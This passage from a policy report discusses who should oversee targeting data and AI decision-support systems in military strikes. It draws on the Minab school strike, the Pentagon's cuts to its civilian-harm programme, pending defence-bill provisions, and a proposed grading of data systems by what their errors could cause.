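The main UN forum on military autonomy is a group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's mandate required it to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

Its subject also fits poorly with cases in which people chose the target from bad data. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that the group has mostly not treated AI as essential to an autonomous weapon. Some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons. The talks could therefore cover a landmine with no computer in it but exclude software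 that scores two million people, because an officer approves each name.

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 deals with AI in the military domain generally and affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. That would include the labeling of training data. But the resolution creates no procedure for inspecting the labels, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

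Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems to help governments decide whether to discuss them together. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third, whereas commanders can use decision-support systems in several. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank can fire at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

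The two kinds of system raise different legal concerns. The user of an autonomous weapon may be unable to foresee or control what it attacks, while the user of a decision-support system may rely on it too much and become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". They accept that the distinction can blur in practice. When an officer approves every name within seconds, the system's output leads almost directly to an attack.

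Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: governments could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. Adding them to the existing talks would use diplomats' existing expertise, but it would also give a slow, consensus-based group a second difficult subject. A separate process could concentrate on overreliance and legal responsibility, though states would have to agree to create it. They think the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three options, and that the choice will depend on political will.

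Their comparison covers AI used in targeting, which they treat as high-risk, but not AI used for supply and maintenance. That limit is reasonable for one study but would be too narrow for a treaty, because a stock record that wrongly shows no smaller bombs could lead a commander to use a larger one. A treaty limited to AI would also not cover ordinary databases such as MIDB.

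## Where oversight could sit

The legal duties in an attack apply mostly to the people who plan or order it, and by the time they act, a wrong record may be years old. Somebody has to check the records, and the systems that carry them, before then. The candidates range from the commander to outside bodies such as inspectors and courts. None of them could have caught every error in the cases described here, so it matters which task each is given.

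### The commander who approves the strike

A commander can already refuse a target and has a legal duty to verify it. Making that officer the main safeguard needs no new staff and leaves one person who cannot shift the blame. The US Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 follows this idea. It would require AI used in targeting to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

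Speed makes oversight difficult. Critics raised the problem at a Washington hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In a sworn declaration that June, the Pentagon's AI chief described strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or one every 173 seconds. Several officers shared that work, so each had more time per target. But an extra hour with a target folder would not have helped a commander whose folder described the Minab school as a naval building.

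Commanders do control the pace. They can cut the list to the number of targets their staff can check, and refuse any target folder that lacks the date of its newest evidence. Human Rights Watch argued in a June 2026 briefing that armed forces cannot use time pressure they created themselves to excuse missing precautions. That is a fair standard for a planned campaign, but someone other than the commander still has to find out whether a building on the list is a school.

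### The owner of each record

The organisation that maintains a record can correct it for all users at once. American commands already limit how old the intelligence on a target may be, but officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stricter system would block attacks on a target whose intelligence had expired until an analyst had checked it again. An officer who wanted to attack anyway would have to give a signed, written reason.

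The work is manageable if the first check is short. If a database holds 100,000 records that each expire after three years, analysts would have to renew about 33,000 a year. At ten minutes each, that would take about 5,600 hours, or the work of about four people. Full vetting of all of them, in batches of 20, would require almost 1,700 batches a year. It would be better to reserve full vetting for sites that have visibly changed and those where the analyst cannot tell.

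Renewing a record could easily become a formality. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its record, and an expiry date would only have prompted another such review. The software should therefore block a renewal unless the analyst attaches evidence newer than the last review, and another agency should recheck a random sample of renewals.

Commanders may also object that a war could start when half their targets have expired. That risk is a good reason to count expired targets in peacetime. A command could report what share of the targets in its war plans have expired, just as it reports what share of its aircraft can fly.

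### The office that connects the systems

The correct information about the hospital in Kunduz and the aid convoy in Gaza existed but did not reach the people who fired, so better records would not have saved either one. Somebody has to test the whole route that information takes, from the first record to the attack. In the United States, the Pentagon's AI office is the natural choice because it runs the software that many officers now use to view their targets.

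A tester could enter a fictional school in the tool that the Minab analyst used in 2019, then check whether a warning reaches the officer who approves strikes and how long it takes. The same test would work for a convoy's route or a hospital's coordinates. It needs no access to real targets, and the result is easy to understand.

Testing every connection would be impossible. The War Data Platform alone draws on more than 700 sources, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. Testers could instead start from the approving officer's screen and work backwards through the feeds that supply it, giving priority to those that carry data on protected sites.

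The AI office has deadlines for connecting systems, so it has a reason to overlook bad results. It could run the routine tests while an independent office repeats some of them without notice.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes similar checks inside military units. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam, and units that use decision-support software would need regular certification. Each unit would also have a "responsible AI officer" to record software flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority, much as the armed services already report accidents.

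The accident model is useful because it can cover mistakes that harmed nobody. When an Israeli language model turned "payment" into "payload" and someone caught the error, other units could have learned from a report. But an officer who reports only AI failures might leave out a case like Minab, where the wrong record was older than the AI. The duty to report should cover any wrong record that reached a target list, whatever kind of system produced it.

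### Specialists in civilian harm

The United States has tried giving this work to dedicated staff. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, to finish by September 2025. It drew on nine studies of earlier failures and created:

- teams at the military commands to map where civilians lived and which services they depended on, and to assess reports of harm;
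- a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, research and advice;
- training for "red teams", whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions, including the identification of a target;
- a department-wide policy, issued in December 2023, and changes to the doctrine on targeting;
- a shared database of civilian harm, which never entered service.

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that six or seven of the plan's objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 (the inspectors give both numbers). But hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The inspectors describe the database as on track in their main finding, but report in an appendix that the people who tested it found it unusable.

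The Joint Staff never set a standard for how much confidence in the intelligence an officer must have before treating a target as positively identified. This omission bears directly on wrong records, since two commands could look at the same old report and reach different decisions, both within the rules.

#### What the Pentagon dismantled

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it heavily. Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut and two rejected all three options, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

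Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but the programme shrank anyway. The committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors. By the start of the war with Iran, the workforce had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, with one person left at Central Command. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre had shrunk from 40 people to nine. Officials told him that the remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

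Federal law still requires the centre and a policy on civilian casualties. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspectors that the department complied because it had given the centre full-time staff and designated a responsible official. The inspectors replied that the law also assigns specific tasks to the centre and the official. Their reading is more convincing, since a centre with nine people and no database cannot do much of what Congress assigned to it.

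In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Seventy staff would be 35 percent of the old workforce, almost exactly what most commanders had asked for a year earlier. The proposal was still pending in August.

#### Whether they should be able to stop a strike

Before the cuts, the staff sometimes acted as a red team and argued against strikes, but public accounts don't describe them as having the power to stop one. Advice may not have been enough at Minab, where commanders reportedly passed over written warnings. In the Belgrade case, the CIA officer who doubted the target had no formal way to raise those doubts.

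The specialist could suspend a planned strike on a fixed site until the commander had answered the objection in writing. Unlike a full veto, this temporary hold would leave the decision with the person legally responsible for it. Strikes to protect troops under fire would be exempt. A hold at Minab would have had little downside, because the target was a building that could still have been struck later.

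Specialists who depend on the commander for their next promotion may hesitate to use the power, so they should report to someone outside the command. Moving the centre to the Joint Staff could help. The specialists also need enough colleagues. At 500 targets a day, the rate in the Pentagon's declaration, Central Command's original team of 16 would have had about 19 minutes of staff time per target if everyone worked ten hours a day on nothing else, and one person working alone would have had 72 seconds.

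The commanders' support is good evidence that such staff are useful, because the staff would slow down the commanders' own work. The commanders were also defending their own budgets, but the whole programme cost only about $80 million a year.

### Inspectors, testers, Congress and courts

Everyone mentioned so far works for the armed forces that carry out the strike. Outsiders have less to lose from finding a mistake, though they usually arrive late and see only part of the evidence.

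The inspector general's report of May 2026 illustrates both points. Without it, the public would know much less about the dismantled programme. But officials refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. Neither of the report's recommendations had been resolved when it was published. The Pentagon received a draft dated 30 September 2025, five months before the Minab strike, but the public version came out ten weeks after the strike.

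A separate DoD Inspector General advisory from February 2026, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, is entirely classified. Secrecy is harder to justify for everything about terminology than for details of current operations, where it is reasonable. A short public summary would let Congress and outside experts ask whether commands had made the changes.

Inspectors tend to check whether staff followed the procedure. In 2021 the DoD Inspector General concluded that Central Command had followed doctrine and its own directives before strikes. But a force can follow the procedure and still attack the wrong building if the procedure accepts an outdated record. In May 2026 the office announced an evaluation of targeting at Southern Command, which covers Latin America (DoD Inspector General, 2026). That evaluation would reveal more if the inspectors compared a sample of target records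 with new evidence.

#### Independent testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new equipment works in realistic conditions, independently of the offices that buy it. This office could run the unannounced tests of whole chains, including exercises with planted errors. The Senate's draft bill would have it test autonomous weapons and military AI. Yet *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

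The office has also removed all its public reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, quotes a letter from two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanding an explanation. The Pentagon says its cuts to the office will save money. They may, but one test that finds a broken link to the no-strike list could be worth more than the savings. Without public reports, outsiders cannot judge whether a smaller office still finds serious faults.

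#### Congress

Congress controls military funding and can question commanders in public. In a Senate hearing, Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Cooper whether Central Command had looked into reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*.

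One question produced, within days, an answer that the Pentagon's own policy had required all along. That answer deserves caution because a command that reviews about 40 reports of its own possible mistakes in a weekend probably relies on its own strike logs. Khan found that many such logs were incomplete in Iraq and Syria.

Funding has been a weaker means of oversight. After the Pentagon cut its request for fiscal 2026, Congress gave the civilian-harm work $11.6 million, 16 percent of the $72.8 million the department had once estimated the work needed. It is unclear whether the money reached the programme.

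#### Courts

A court can order a government to produce evidence and award compensation to victims. Human Rights Watch wants states to create accessible ways to seek redress for harm involving military AI. American judges have mostly stayed out of such disputes. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles destroyed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked the factory to chemical weapons. The court held that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack.

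In 2022, a Dutch court went further and held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not shown that it had enough information to treat the compound as a military target. The ruling came too late to protect anyone there, but it gives governments a reason to keep dated evidence for every target, since they may have to prove what they knew.

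### Proposals aimed at AI

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains the most detailed American proposals. The armed services committees of both chambers approved their versions in June 2026, and the two chambers usually agree on a joint text in December or January. The main provisions on AI are:

| Version | Section | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1647 | Human supervision of autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting; two risk tiers; realistic tests; records of how a system selected targets; a collection of reports on failures and near misses |
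| Senate | 1653 | A clear human chain of command for every use of force |
| House | 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| House | 1524 | An update of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force |

The Senate's version is stricter, and its records of target selection would help investigators learn how a school got on a target list. The House's version has the better scope, because software can influence a strike long before an officer decides on it. Just Security points out that the bills contain little about the stage when analysts develop targets. The table's provisions on testing and incident reporting also apply only to AI or autonomous systems, so a wrong record from an ordinary database such as MIDB could still enter a carefully tested program.

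Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states excluded unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, kept the speed and number of decisions within what people can handle, and made each result traceable. The condition on data addresses the source of many of the errors this report describes. A moratorium is also easier to state than a standard for good use, and it puts the burden of proof on the armed forces.

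But an army could deny that AI was the basis for a decision, as the IDF does with Lavender. A moratorium would also leave old databases in use. States would have to make clear that armies could still use AI to look for reasons to cancel a strike, such as a new playground in a satellite image.

### Reviewing a system by its effect

These proposals define what they cover by type of technology. Oversight could instead cover any system whose output can change who or what is attacked. A system would qualify if changing one of its outputs, and nothing else, would change the attack.

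Oversight would clearly cover a school's entry in the target database, whether a person typed it or an AI model suggested it. If an analyst changes the function code from "school" to "naval facility", the building can move from the no-strike list to the target list.

The munitions record is less straightforward. If it wrongly shows that no small bombs are in stock, the target stays the same, but the larger bomb used instead may kill the family next door. A strict reading of "who or what is attacked" would exclude the family because they are not the target. The test should therefore also cover people the attack is likely to harm. It would then apply to the munitions record when targeting software uses that record to choose a weapon.

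A payroll file shows why the need for review has to depend on who has the data and how they could use it. While only the pay office uses the file, it would not need special review, because an error in a soldier's salary does not affect any attack. But if the file includes home addresses, an enemy who obtains it can use it to choose victims, as the Taliban could with the former Afghan government's payroll. Accurate records make that danger worse, so the review should cover who can access the file and how much information it contains.

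An army could use an enemy's payroll file for targeting. For example, an intelligence agency might capture the payroll of an enemy's interior ministry and label everyone on it an "operative" to train software that rates people. The training data would then include police clerks as examples of fighters. The file would need the strictest review once it was used this way, even though its contents had not changed.

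#### Does this cover everything?

Almost any record can affect an attack through a long enough chain of events. A late fuel delivery may ground one aircraft, so that another flies the mission with a different bomb. If lawyers and testers had to review every system that holds such records, they would have no time for the target database, and officers would soon treat the review as a formality.

The answer is to grade the review by what a mistake could do and how likely someone is to notice it first. One possible scale is:

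| Grade | What a wrong or leaked output could do | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Make a person or place a target, or remove its protection | School's database entry; training labels for people | Fresh, independent evidence before an attack; expiry dates; planted errors |
| Medium | Change the weapon, the timing or what the crew can see | Munitions stock; aircraft readiness | Tests of the feed; a saved copy of the data behind each strike |
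| Exposure | Help an enemy find people | Payroll with addresses; relocation list | Limits on access, copying and contents |
| Low | Affect an attack only through a long chain of other decisions | Canteen orders; routine fuel accounts | Normal administration, plus incident reports |

The number of errors in a data system is a poor guide to where reviewers should work. To use invented figures, suppose a force has 300 wrong function codes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a mistaken strike, and 30,000 wrong stock entries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a strike deadlier. On average, the wrong codes would cause 3 mistaken strikes and the wrong stock entries would make 0.3 strikes deadlier, even though there are a hundred times as many wrong stock entries.

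Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the office that owns a system will be tempted to give it a low grade, so the independent testers should be able to raise the grade. Incident reports should trigger a regrade. The best time to set a grade is when someone asks to connect a new data source to targeting software, because a named person already has to approve the connection and can ask what would happen if the data were wrong. A feed that a command requests during a war might have to go into use the same day, but it could carry a visible "unreviewed" mark until someone had checked it.
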